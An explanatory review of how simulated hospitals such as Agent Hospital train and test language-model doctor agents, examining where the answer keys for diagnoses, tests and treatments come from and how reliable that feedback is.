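# Where correct diagnoses come from in simulated hospitals, and how reliable the feedback is

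## How a simulated hospital teaches a doctor agent

A simulated hospital is a software environment in which language models play the patients, the staff, or both. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when developers give it a role, a set of possible actions and a record of past events. In a simulated hospital, the doctor agent chooses tests, diagnoses and recommends treatment, while each patient agent answers questions from a written case file. Researchers use these hospitals to evaluate doctor agents without involving real patients. Some also use them to train doctor agents. The agent handles a series of cases, is told after each one whether it was right, and is supposed to improve.

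The central example of such training is Agent Hospital, from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Li, Wang and colleagues described it in version 1 of *Agent Hospital* (May 2024), and version 3 of the paper (Li, Lai and colleagues, January 2025) covers a much larger hospital. Liu, Ding and colleagues, who built a later system of the same kind, credit Agent Hospital in *OpenHospital* (2026) with pioneering the simulation of hospital work as a closed loop.

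The main claim is that doctor agents improve by treating simulated patients, without hand-labelled training data. When Tsinghua AIR announced version 1, it said the virtual doctor had diagnosed nearly 10,000 virtual patients, which would take a human doctor about two years. Wei (2026) reports in *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* that a healthcare support system with the same name has since entered extended trials at six Beijing hospitals.

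### Kenneth Morgan's visit

Both versions of the paper illustrate the hospital with a patient agent called Kenneth Morgan, who has a skin complaint. In version 3, which gives more detail, Morgan is 55 and has had chickenpox. The simulation assigns him a disease, herpes zoster (shingles), and a language model then writes the rest of his file to fit that disease, including his test results.

Morgan wakes up with red, painful, blistered skin and goes to the hospital. At the triage station he describes his symptoms to a nurse agent, Katherine Li, who sends him to dermatology. He registers, waits, and describes the symptoms again to Robert Thompson, the dermatologist agent, who decides he needs a test. A nurse agent hands over the test report, and Thompson reads it, names a disease and prescribes medication. Morgan collects the medication from the pharmacy on his way home. He later reports on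 his health, and if he has not recovered after several days, he returns to the hospital and repeats the process.

At the first consultation, the doctor agent's prompt contains Morgan's basic details, medical history and symptoms. The test results are added once the report exists. The disease stays hidden from both the doctor agent and the patient agent throughout, so Morgan cannot reveal it in conversation. To keep the test reports from revealing it, the model is instructed not to name the disease when writing them.

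The doctor agent gets a list of candidate diagnoses, which a dermatologist in a clinic would not have. In version 1 the list held all eight diseases in the simulation, and the doctor agent had to pick one. It also picked one test from sixteen and one of three treatment plans, for mild, moderate or severe illness. Version 3 keeps a candidate list for each department but lets the doctor agent propose another diagnosis if nothing on the list fits.

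Morgan's results all point to the varicella-zoster virus (VZV). His blood contains antibodies to it, cell samples from the rash contain viral protein and the typical giant cells, and the fluid in his blisters contains viral DNA. Before Thompson answers, the software adds six items from memory to the prompt. Three are earlier cases: two patients in their early fifties with similar symptoms and a diagnosis of shingles, and a 37-year-old with chickenpox. The other three are short rules, including that the risk of shingles rises with age and that people who have had chickenpox are more likely to develop it. Thompson diagnoses herpes zoster (shingles), which matches the hidden disease.

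The third rule came from an earlier misdiagnosis of shingles as chickenpox. It recommends attention to "distinguishing features such as viral infections like VZV", but VZV causes both diseases, so finding it cannot tell them apart. The rule does no harm here, because Morgan's age and history favour shingles anyway. Still, Li and colleagues chose this case to show the method working, and one of the three rules in it gives no useful medical guidance.

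### Two stores of text

Morgan's visit does not change Thompson's language model. Agent Hospital runs on commercial models whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to text, stay fixed. "Learning" here means that two stores of text grow and that the software searches them for similar items when the next patient arrives.

Everything that enters the stores depends on the verdict, the right-or-wrong signal that follows each decision. In version 1, Li and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct only if the disease name is the same as the patient's actual disease. The reference diagnosis is the disease the simulation treats as correct for the case. The doctor agent's diagnosis is checked against it without waiting for Morgan to recover.

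A correct answer goes into the case base, which version 1 called the medical record library. Each entry pairs a question with an answer. For a diagnosis, the question is the symptoms and test results, and the answer is the accepted diagnosis. In version 1, the answer also included the reasoning that led to the diagnosis. Doctor agents also "read" between shifts. The software turns medical documents into multiple-choice questions and adds those the doctor agent answers correctly to the case base.

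An incorrect answer leads to reflection, in which the model receives the case, its wrong answer and the reference answer, and writes a rule in ordinary language that should prevent the same mistake. If the rule passes an admission check, it enters the experience base. Tests, diagnoses and treatments have separate stores, so a lesson about ordering blood tests does not turn up when the task is to name a disease.

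To retrieve this material, the software runs every stored question and then the new case through an embedding model, a program that converts text into a long list of numbers. It compares the lists by cosine similarity, which for two lists u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). This equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. In version 1, the software selects the three most similar cases and the three most similar rules. The language model then classifies each rule as helpful or unhelpful for the new case, and the software drops those classified as unhelpful. The remaining rules go into the prompt along with the old cases, which serve as worked examples.

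These methods are also used outside medicine. *EvoClinician* (2026), which presents another self-improving diagnostic agent, describes retrieval-augmented generation (adding retrieved text to a prompt) as a standard template for external memory, and traces the storing of self-criticism to earlier work on language agents. Developers can add a memory to a model whose weights they can't access, and anyone can read what the agent has stored. The weakness is that cosine similarity measures resemblance, not accuracy, so a mistaken entry about blisters is as likely to be retrieved for a patient with blisters as a correct one.

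### Scale and results

Version 1 covered only eight respiratory diseases, among them influenza A, influenza B, COVID-19 and bronchial asthma, with 10,000 simulated patients for training and 500 for testing. Each disease had about 1,250 training patients, divided evenly between mild, moderate and severe cases. Morgan's skin complaint illustrated the workflow and was not part of these experiments. The doctor agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Without any memory, it scored below 40% on all three tasks. Random guessing among the eight diseases would give 12.5% on diagnosis. The best accuracies Li and colleagues report after training are 88% for choosing a test, 95.6% for diagnosis and 77.6% for treatment. The treatment figure is lower partly because a wrong diagnosis made the treatment count as wrong too.

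Version 3 has 339 diseases in 21 clinical departments. The 32 departments mentioned in the main text include 11, such as pathology and pharmacology, that see no patients. Each clinical department trained its doctor agent on up to 20,000 patients, except for one run in the respiratory department that went to 50,000. Li and colleagues then tested each department on 200 separate simulated patients. Average diagnostic accuracy rose from 76.98% to 95.31%, cutting the share of wrong diagnoses by about four fifths.

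| Department | Choice of test, before → after | Diagnosis, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 61.0% → 97.0% | 63.5% → 92.0% |
| Immunology | 71.5% → 100.0% | 67.5% → 87.5% |
| Cardiology | 52.5% → 96.0% | 68.0% → 93.5% |
| Neurology | 84.5% → 99.0% | 74.5% → 88.0% |
| Dermatology | 55.5% → 94.5% | 77.0% → 93.0% |
| Psychiatry | 23.5% → 99.5% | 78.0% → 97.5% |
| Hematology | 88.5% → 99.5% | 92.0% → 100.0% |
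| All 21 departments | 66.14% → 98.76% | 76.98% → 95.31% |

The gain appears in every department, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Figures for single diseases are much less reliable, because 200 test patients spread over roughly 16 diseases is only about a dozen per disease. The most striking figure in the main text is for rheumatic heart disease, where accuracy rose from 9% to 82%. Those percentages would match an increase from one to nine correct answers out of eleven.

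Most of the improvement comes early. In cardiology and nephrology, the agents improve fastest over the first 2,000 patients and more slowly after that. The cardiology agent got markedly worse between 12,000 and 14,000 patients, before the overall trend recovered. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have learned some unhelpful lessons, but they did not trace the drop to particular entries in memory. They expect good lessons to outweigh bad ones in the long run.

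The averages also call for caution because the test patients, though new and so impossible for the doctor agent to have memorised, come from the same process as the training patients. With more than a thousand training patients for a typical disease, a search for similar cases will usually find several that a language model wrote from the same description of the same illness. High accuracy then shows that the doctor agent has learned to recover the label behind this kind of file. It may have learned some medicine or how the generator writes about a disease such as shingles, and the score doesn't show which. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), says more generally that "success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity."

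Later simulators have produced smaller gains from much the same loop, in which a doctor agent learns from its disagreements with a hidden answer. In OpenHospital, 38 doctor agents in 19 departments reflect on each case against a ground-truth diagnosis. Liu and colleagues deliberately included rare diseases and patients with two diseases at once, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34% over 22 batches of about 500 patients. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) splits every case into separate views for the patient agent, the examination service and a manager. Only the manager holds the reference diagnosis, and it scores the result. On 200 unseen cases, a doctor agent with a well-filled memory needed about 0.9 fewer steps per case than one without, and its combined score for quality and cost rose by 0.048. These systems can't be ranked against Agent Hospital by their numbers because their models,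 cases and scoring differ, but the smaller gains suggest that Agent Hospital's jump of 18 percentage points was specific to its environment.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The Tsinghua team named its training method MedAgent-Zero after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that mastered the board game Go. "Zero" means that the method uses no manually labelled data. In version 3, Li and colleagues write that if skills from the virtual hospital carry over to real medicine, it becomes possible to create AI doctors that surpass humans, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

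AlphaGo Zero began with random play and no human games to learn from. In the words of Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, it "becomes its own teacher". Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the procedure. A neural network looks at a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. A search through possible continuations turns p into a better set of move probabilities, π, and the program plays against itself using those. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the winner, recorded as z = +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

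l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the middle one brings the network's moves closer to those the search selected, and the last keeps the weights small. After training for three days on 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, where the rules again determine the score of the final position.

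Like AlphaGo Zero, Agent Hospital has unlimited practice and needs no human labellers. But AlphaGo Zero changes its weights, while the Tsinghua doctor agent only changes what it can look up. The more serious difference is in z, the result of the game. The rules of Go define the winner as the player with the higher score, so z is always correct. Agent Hospital uses a written answer key instead, which has no such guarantee. The label on Morgan's file is the disease the simulation chose at the start, so nobody had to add it by hand.

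This also sets Agent Hospital apart from the ideal of self-evolution in the 2026 survey *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. In that ideal, the agent itself generates the learning signal, applies the update and evaluates the result. Thompson writes his own rules, but the signal that prompts them comes from the answer key.

The label in a simulated case is correct by definition. Morgan has shingles because the simulation gave him shingles, much as a Go player has won because the rules count the points that way. But the doctor agent has to reason from symptoms and test results that a language model wrote, and these may not fit that disease. Suppose the hidden disease is still shingles, but the file describes blisters at different stages all over the body, in a man who has never had chickenpox or the vaccine. A competent dermatologist would diagnose chickenpox. A doctor agent that did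 the same would be marked wrong and write a rule against its own sound reasoning, while one that answered "shingles" would have its answer stored as an example for later cases.

The rules of Go decide who wins, so a winning move counts however strange it looks. This allowed AlphaGo Zero to learn to choose opening sequences that professionals had not known. A doctor agent is graded against an answer key, so it is marked wrong when its diagnosis fits the evidence better than the one in the key.

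So the value of this practice depends on the answer key, which raises three questions. Where does the key come from when a language model wrote the patient's case? How often is its verdict misleading, meaning that it differs from what competent clinicians would say about the same decision on the same evidence? And when a misleading verdict is stored in memory as a lesson, does the damage stay in that entry, or does it spread to later decisions and to the rules the doctor agent writes after them?

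## Where the correct diagnosis comes from

In version 3 of the Agent Hospital paper, Li and colleagues describe how the software first picks a department and a disease. A language model then writes the patient's name, sex and age, followed by the medical history, symptoms and test reports. It works from a knowledge base of reference text about each disease. That text links shingles to age over 50 and earlier chickenpox, which is why Kenneth Morgan, a patient with shingles, is 55 and has had chickenpox.

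A doctor in a clinic works the other way, from symptoms and test results back to a disease, and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. The software assigned Morgan's disease without anyone diagnosing him.

Version 1 follows the same order in fewer steps. Healthy residents wake up and contract a disease at random, in a mild, moderate or severe form. GPT-3.5 then writes the whole record, including the results of every test the doctor agent might order. The doctor agent's choice of tests only determines which of these results the agent sees.

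In version 3, the prompt for the test reports gives the model the role of a medical expert in the relevant department, along with the patient's details, the name and severity of the disease, the symptoms, a list of tests and a reference standard for them. The results should be "diverse, definite" and resemble real cases, without naming the disease. A quality-control agent then checks the finished file against the knowledge base. This check can catch departures from the knowledge base, but not mistakes in the knowledge base itself.

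### The reference text

In version 1, Li and colleagues say they took their information on the eight respiratory diseases primarily from the eighth edition of *Infectious Diseases*, a Chinese textbook that their reference list dates to 2013. The textbook can't have covered COVID-19, which is one of the eight and did not appear until 2019. Version 3 prints almost the same passage on COVID-19 but credits the Baidu Health Encyclopedia, an online reference run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Version 1's account of its sources is therefore incomplete for at least this disease.

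Version 3 uses several sources to choose its 339 diseases. GPT-4 sorted the test questions of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, into departments, which became the hospital's departments. The team then took common diseases for each clinical department from DXY, a Chinese medical website, and added GPT-4's suggestions where a department had too few.

Each patient agent has one assigned disease for the doctor agent to find, and that disease is always on the list. Real clinics also see people whose symptoms are never explained and people who turn out to have nothing wrong with them. A doctor agent trained in Agent Hospital gets no practice in saying that the evidence is insufficient.

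### Three meanings of "correct"

A reference diagnosis can be correct in three senses. The first is that the software assigned that disease to the patient, which is true of every case by definition. The second is that the written file supports the disease, so that a competent clinician who read it would accept the diagnosis. The third is that the disease is the most probable explanation of the file, given how common different diseases are among real patients. A diagnosis that is correct in the first sense may not be correct in the other two.

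In version 1, Li and colleagues print one complete generated record, and it clearly does not support its label. The patient, 42-year-old Kenneth Morgan, has diabetes and chronic lung disease, and his assigned disease is severe acute nasopharyngitis, the common cold. But he has a high fever, trouble breathing and a complete loss of smell and taste. His blood sample contains a protein from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and he tests positive for its genetic material and for antibodies to it. A lung scan shows the hazy patches typical of COVID-19 pneumonia.

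COVID-19 was one of the eight diagnoses on the doctor agent's list. A competent doctor would choose it, but the software would mark that answer wrong.

The record's blood results list lactate dehydrogenase, muscle enzymes, myoglobin, troponin, ferritin and D-dimer, much as the COVID-19 passage in the knowledge base does, so the model may have written a COVID-19 file that ended up with the wrong label. The severity setting may also have contributed. A third of the cases of every disease are severe, so the training set contains 418 severe colds. Real colds are rarely severe, and a model that has to write a severe one may end up describing a more dangerous infection.

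One record isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur. But Li and colleagues chose to print this one, and they write that their cases strictly follow medical principles and that the process included manual checks. They acknowledge as a limitation that generated records may differ from real ones.

Another case in version 1 has the opposite error. A patient has had throat discomfort, a dry cough and a dry mouth for two weeks, and a blood test suggests a bacterial infection. The reference diagnosis is chronic bronchitis, which doctors usually define as a cough with phlegm lasting at least three months a year for two years in a row. The doctor agent got this case wrong without its memory. When it could use its memory, it received three earlier cases labelled chronic bronchitis and a rule that rejected the common cold in favour of chronic bronchitis. It then diagnosed chronic bronchitis,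 and the software accepted the answer.

Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the two memory stores complement each other. The stores did help the agent find the label. But a two-week cough is too short to meet the usual definition of chronic bronchitis, so the agent had learned how this simulation uses the term.

A label can also fit its file and still not be the best answer. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and aching muscles, and no test has identified the virus. If the software assigned influenza B, the label fits the file, but influenza A causes the same symptoms. A doctor should then name whichever of the two is more common.

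### How accurate a doctor can be

The best possible accuracy follows from two sets of numbers. Let P(d) be the share of patients who have disease d, and P(E|d) the probability that a patient with disease d shows the findings E, meaning the symptoms, history and test results together. The share of all patients who have both the disease and the findings is P(d)P(E|d). A doctor who sees E can name only one disease, and does best by naming the one for which this product is largest. Adding up over all possible findings gives the ceiling:

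maximum accuracy = Σ_E max_d P(d)P(E|d)

No doctor, human or artificial, can do better on average from the same findings, however many patients it has treated. Only better evidence, such as another test, can raise this limit on accuracy. In version 1, the doctor agent could order only one test per patient, so a poor choice of test also lowered the diagnostic accuracy it could reach.

The highest accuracy a doctor can reach depends partly on how common each disease is. Suppose a simulation has only influenza A and influenza B, equally common. A test identifies the virus in 20% of cases, and nothing distinguishes the two in the other 80%. The doctor gets all of the clear cases right. Because the viruses are equally common, any strategy gets half of the ambiguous cases right on average, so the highest possible accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

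If influenza A is three times as common as B among real patients, the sensible policy is to answer A in every ambiguous case. With real patients, this policy is wrong in a quarter of the ambiguous cases, and overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. In the simulation, it is wrong in half of them. After each of those extra errors, the doctor agent is told to reflect on a mistake, although its answer was the best available.

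The agent also can't learn from the simulation which policy is better. Always answering A in ambiguous cases scores 60% in the simulation, and so does always answering B. With real patients, the first policy would score 80% and the second 40%. Practising on more simulated patients doesn't help, because which policy is better depends on how common each virus really is, and the simulation makes them equally common.

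Version 1 did use an equal split. The doctor agent did worst on influenza B in choosing tests, in diagnosis and in treatment. GPT-3.5 may have tended to answer influenza A, which causes more illness in most years, and this would have led to more errors on balanced data. Li and colleagues don't report which diseases the agent named instead, so this is a guess.

The actual files can't have been as ambiguous as those in the invented example. If the best diagnostic accuracy, 95.6%, refers to the 500 test patients, the agent made 22 mistakes. The test set contained 123 patients with influenza A or B. Even if all 22 mistakes were among them, the agent would have diagnosed about 82% of them correctly, well above 60%. Most of the files therefore contained something that distinguished influenza A from B. In real patients, the symptoms are too similar to tell them apart without a laboratory test. The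 simulated reports may have included such test results, or the model may have described the two diseases in recognisably different ways.

Very high scores in version 3 raise the same question. The haematology agent diagnosed all 200 test patients correctly. The diseases in that department include leukaemia, anaemia and leukopenia (a shortage of white blood cells), and leukaemia often causes the other two. For the agent to score 100%, the patient files must have kept apart conditions that commonly occur together in real patients.

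Neurology has the opposite difficulty because some of its disease labels overlap. It lists stroke, cerebral infarction and cerebral ischaemia separately, but ischaemia is the lack of blood that causes infarction, the death of brain tissue, and infarction is the most common kind of stroke. Version 1 accepted only the exact disease name. If version 3 does too, a doctor agent can describe the patient's condition accurately and still be marked wrong. That would help explain why neurology's final accuracy of 88% is among the lowest of the 21 departments.

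### Typical patients and real ones

The ceiling depends on P(E|d) as well as on disease frequency, and the call for "definite" results may distort P(E|d). In another invented example, half of the patients have a disease, and a test for it is positive in 70% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. After a negative result, the chance of disease is still 24%. If the simulation makes the test positive in 98% of patients with the disease, that chance falls to 2%. A doctor agent trained on those files would learn to rule the disease out after a negative result that should leave considerable doubt.

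It is less clear whether models exaggerate in this way. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* that laboratory results invented by prompted models pointed to the diagnosis less strongly than real ones did. Those models were filling gaps in real patients' records, which is a different task from writing a patient from scratch. Still, the finding suggests that a model given the diagnosis does not always make it too obvious.

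Age and sex can mislead too. According to one of the rules retrieved for Morgan, about half of shingles cases occur in people over 50, so about half occur in younger people. If a model given "more common over 50" makes nearly every shingles patient 55, a modest tendency becomes a reliable clue, and the doctor agent may then overlook shingles in a 30-year-old.

There is evidence of this tendency in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (Zack et al., 2024) compared patient descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for a range of diseases with real patient populations. GPT-4 exaggerated known differences between demographic groups and produced stereotyped patients. The study did not cover Agent Hospital's files, and newer models may behave differently, but the task was close to the one Agent Hospital's generator performs.

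Liu and colleagues tried to prevent such problems in OpenHospital. Their knowledge base covers 583 diseases and 467 pairs of diseases that occur together. The software builds each patient in several passes, applies what they call epidemiological constraints to the patient's attributes, and enforces consistency between symptoms, test findings and diagnosis. This should produce more plausible patients, but it does not by itself make the mix of diseases match that of any real clinic. OpenHospital also deliberately includes rare diseases, which tends to move the mix further from a real clinic's.

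If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a training set of 20,000 patients that matched real frequencies would contain about two examples, too few to learn from. Balanced data gives the agent practice with rare and dangerous diseases, but the agent may come to expect them too often.

Developers could correct for this afterwards if the doctor agent gave probabilities instead of a single name. They would multiply each disease's probability by the ratio of its real frequency to its simulated frequency, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In the influenza example, if the agent gave each virus 50% in an ambiguous case, the corrected probabilities would be 75% for A and 25% for B. Agent Hospital's case base stores only the accepted diagnosis, so its cases can't be corrected this way.

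The other remedy is to generate patients in realistic proportions from the start. Li and colleagues note that they can choose the mix of diseases, ages, sexes and countries, and they propose using this control to reduce bias. Unrealistic frequencies are therefore the easiest of these faults to fix, although someone has to decide whose frequencies to use. The balance between influenza A and B, for example, changes from one winter to the next. A file that contradicts its own label, like the one for the severe cold, is harder to deal with because someone has to read it to find the contradiction.

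### Other sources of the answer

Some simulators take their cases from exam questions or real patients' records, rather than having software pick a disease and a model write a file around it. AgentClinic, a simulator from 2024, takes many of its cases from MedQA exam questions, and Zhang built MedEvoEval's 700 cases from the Chinese part of the same collection. Zhu and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and took the main diagnosis recorded for each stay as the correct one. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records of visits to general practitioners (GPs).

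*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Agent Hospital's method. Its software draws a disease from a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to their symptoms, and a language model writes a patient to match. A panel of clinicians could also supply the correct diagnosis by reading the file independently and voting.

| Source of the reference diagnosis | Used in | Characteristic error |
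|---|---|---|
| Disease picked by the software | Agent Hospital, OpenHospital | The file may fit another disease better, and the designers decide how common each disease is |
| Knowledge graph | ClinDEF | Patients are too typical |
| Exam question | AgentClinic, MedEvoEval | The mix of diseases follows the syllabus, and the details all point to one answer |
| Hospital discharge diagnosis | MIMIC-IV | The key repeats the hospital's mistakes and may rest on evidence the doctor agent never sees |
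| GP record checked by physicians | GPAgentBench-2K | Patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain are missing |
| Panel of clinicians | Samples of cases, because of the cost | Members disagree, or share the same blind spot |

ClinDEF is an example of a simulation with "too typical" cases. Its prompt for writing a case requires test results that match the typical picture of the disease. During the consultation, another model answers test requests and is instructed to report "normal" for any test unrelated to the disease. Real patients often have abnormal results unrelated to their complaint, such as mildly raised cholesterol in someone with a rash. In ClinDEF an abnormal result is almost always a clue, so a doctor agent rarely has to decide whether to ignore one.

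Tang and colleagues accept that real cases remain the gold standard. They generate new ones mainly because a model under test may have seen published cases during training and could remember the answers. They also argue that clean files make it easier to attribute a wrong answer to the doctor agent rather than to a gap in the record. Five clinicians judged 93.5% of a sample of the generated cases coherent and realistic. The task is still hard when the answer is stipulated, because the doctor agents had no list of candidate diseases and had to gather their own evidence. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 72.87% of the time.

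One advantage of exam questions is that people wrote both the case and the answer. But examiners write each question so that one option is clearly best, and they choose diseases that students should know, whether or not those diseases are common. Exam keys also contain mistakes. Converting a question into a simulated patient can change the case too. Two physicians found the diagnosis intact in all 50 conversions they checked for MedEvoEval, though Zhang warns that the process may still distort the wording, the tests or the mix of diseases.

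MedEvoEval also handles overlapping disease names better than version 1 of Agent Hospital did. Each file comes with acceptable alternative names for the disease, and MedEvoEval scores each diagnosis on five levels, from exact or clinically equivalent down to dangerous or clearly wrong. A doctor agent that names a disease closely related to the correct one can receive partial credit.

Real records help ensure that the findings support the diagnosis, because both came from the same patient, but their timing can differ. In the MIMIC-IV data that Zhu and colleagues prepared, the test results come from within 24 hours before or after admission, while the recorded diagnosis may depend on a biopsy or scan from later in the stay. An answer that was reasonable on the first day can then count as wrong. Case descriptions written after the fact can also make the task too easy by revealing the diagnosis.

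Chen and colleagues did the most to make sure that the evidence supports the answer. Two senior physicians reviewed every case. When the GP had diagnosed and treated the patient, they kept the case only if the diagnosis was correct, the record could confirm it, the disease was common enough in general practice and the treatment was suitable. When the GP had referred the patient to a specialist, they checked that the referral was necessary and went to the right specialty. This left 2,428 cases.

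That review would have excluded the severe cold with a positive COVID-19 test. It would also have excluded many ordinary visits, in which a GP makes a reasonable guess, treats the patient and waits to see what happens. Filtering out unconfirmed diagnoses improves the answer key but removes much of the uncertainty that makes general practice difficult.

GPAgentBench-2K preserves some of that difficulty by making referral a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 named diseases more accurately than the other 15 models, at 70.0%, but it also tried to manage 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist instead of referring them. Agent Hospital's diagnosis task would not detect this weakness because it has no referral option and scores only the disease name.

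A panel of clinicians would come closest to measuring feedback fidelity, which is how often the software's verdict agrees with competent clinicians' judgment on the same evidence. The main obstacle is cost. Tang and colleagues paid five reviewers $750 in total to check 200 cases, or $3.75 per case. At that price, reviewing 20,000 patients in each of Agent Hospital's 21 clinical departments would cost about $1.6 million, and diagnosing them from scratch would cost more because it takes longer than checking a diagnosis. Reviewing a few hundred cases per department would be affordable and would show how often the files support their labels.

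### Mistakes in real records

A diagnosis in a real patient's record is a doctor's conclusion, and doctors make mistakes. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimated that about 5% of US adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach and colleagues, 2024) found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of these patients.

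Neither figure measures the share of wrong labels in a dataset such as MIMIC-IV. The 5% counts people per year, not diagnoses, and the 23% comes from patients who did badly. Both studies also count late diagnoses, and the final record may then be right. The share of wrong discharge diagnoses could therefore be much lower than 23%, though it is unlikely to be zero. Measuring it would require clinicians to review the records, as Chen and colleagues' physicians did.

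These mistakes also differ in kind from those in generated files, where a language model might label a case of COVID-19 as a cold for no medical reason. Doctors' errors tend to follow a pattern, because doctors more often miss diseases that are rare or present in an unusual way. A doctor agent trained on their records would be rewarded for missing the same diseases. If it recognised one that the hospital had missed, its correct diagnosis wouldn't match the key and would count as an error.

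## Where correct tests and treatment outcomes come from

The doctor agent chooses a test before naming the disease and a treatment afterwards. In version 1 of Agent Hospital, the software marks both choices against answers written in advance, and neither mark depends on whether the patient gets better.

### The list of accepted tests

Li and colleagues count the doctor agent's choice among the sixteen tests as correct if it is on a pre-written list of suitable tests, which usually has several entries. The best accuracy after training was 88%.

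Every test on such a list earns the same mark, but tests differ in how much they help. If s stands for the symptoms, r for the test result and d for a disease, the value of a test is the amount it adds to the doctor's chance of naming the right disease:

value = Σ_r P(r|s) max_d P(d|s,r) − max_d P(d|s)

In an invented example, the symptoms leave influenza A and influenza B equally likely. A blood count that looks the same in both has a value of 0, because the doctor will be right half the time with or without it. A viral test that identifies the right virus 90% of the time has a value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If both tests are on the list, the software marks both as correct.

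The choice matters a great deal in the record of the severe "cold" that looks like COVID-19. Its nucleic acid test is positive for SARS-CoV-2, though its viral antigen test is negative. A doctor who saw a patient with a high fever and no sense of smell would want the nucleic acid test, but the software would accept it only if the list for this patient, whose assigned disease is a cold, included it. Doctors often order tests to rule out a disease worse than the most likely one, and a list built around the assigned disease may omit such tests.

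The marks for the test and the diagnosis can also differ. With only its case base to help, the doctor agent chose a test that the software marked wrong for the patient labelled as having chronic bronchitis, but still gave the accepted diagnosis. In version 3, the psychiatry agent chose an accepted test for 23.5% of patients before training but diagnosed 78% correctly. After training, its score for tests was 99.5%. Psychiatrists diagnose mainly by talking to patients, so the agent may have learned which tests this simulation marks as correct, rather than which ones a psychiatrist needs.

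Later simulators also account for unnecessary tests. OpenHospital (Liu et al.) measures precision, the share of ordered tests that are on the standard list. Precision rose from 45.05% to 61.31% during training. This measure discourages unnecessary tests but doesn't penalise leaving out tests on the list. If the list has four tests, an agent that orders only one of them scores 100%, while an agent that orders all four and one extra scores 80%.

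Zhang's MedEvoEval instead deducts points for tests. A fully correct diagnosis adds 0.30 to the combined score, and each test subtracts about 0.05, including the penalty for the turn it uses. This is closer to the trade-off a doctor faces, although the designer sets the penalties. Requesting a test that is missing from the case file carries an extra penalty, even if a doctor would reasonably have ordered it.

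### Picking a treatment plan

In version 1, the correct treatment plan is the one of three that matches the severity the simulation assigned before GPT-3.5 wrote the file. A wrong diagnosis makes the treatment wrong too. The best accuracy was 77.6%.

Most of the treatment errors were probably about severity. If the best scores for diagnosis and treatment came from the same point in training, wrong diagnoses account for only 4.4 of the 22.4 percentage points of treatment error. The other 18 points come from cases where the agent named the right disease but misjudged how ill the patient was. The treatment task therefore largely tests whether the agent can read severity from the patient's file.

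The treatment plans in the knowledge base are short and give no drug doses. The plan for mild COVID-19 is rest, good nutrition and antiviral drugs. The plan for severe COVID-19 is lying face down for at least 12 hours a day, support for breathing and circulation, and immunoglobulin. The mild plan includes antivirals for everyone, whereas doctors often reserve them for patients at high risk of getting worse. An agent that made this distinction could not express it.

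Under the rule about wrong diagnoses, the software can also mark a treatment wrong when it would have worked. Doctors use the same antiviral drugs for influenza A and influenza B. If the agent confuses the two but picks the plan for the right severity, the software marks the treatment wrong, even though a real patient would probably do just as well.

In version 3, Li and colleagues again define a treatment task, but their results for the 21 departments cover only tests and diagnoses. The only treatment accuracy reported for simulated patients in either version is therefore the 77.6% from version 1, which covers eight respiratory diseases. They list as a limitation that their agents "can only recommend high-level treatment plans". A usable prescription for Kenneth Morgan's shingles would need a drug, a dose suited to his kidneys and a start date soon after the rash appeared.

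Even when the diagnosis is clear, there may be no single correct treatment. Version 3 includes an exam question about a 29-year-old woman with an overactive thyroid. Three AI systems recognised the condition, but one chose methimazole, one propranolol and one radioiodine. The answer key lists only methimazole as correct, but doctors use all three, for different purposes and often in combination.

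### Simulated recovery

Whether a treatment plan matches the answer key doesn't establish whether it helps the patient. Agent Hospital does simulate what happens after the visit. In version 1, patients get better or worse depending on how well the treatment works, and those who get worse return the next day.

A language model predicts these changes. Li and colleagues write that a template for the simulation includes the patient's symptoms, the prescribed plan and the diagnosed disease. As they describe it, the diagnosed disease is the doctor agent's diagnosis, which may be wrong. They don't say whether the model also receives the hidden disease.

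If the template doesn't include the patient's actual disease, the model could predict that a misdiagnosed patient will recover. Suppose a patient has asthma, and the doctor agent diagnoses a cold and prescribes rest. The model then has to predict what happens to someone with a cold who rests, and it would probably predict that he recovers within a week or two. Symptoms such as wheezing might lead it to predict a slower recovery, but nothing in the template shows that the diagnosis is wrong. If the template also included the asthma, the model could predict that the attacks would continue.

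Both versions describe follow-up as part of how the doctor agent learns. According to version 1, reports from patients help doctors improve their stored records. In version 3, Li and colleagues add that real doctors often never hear whether a treatment worked, and that this feedback is much easier to get in a simulation.

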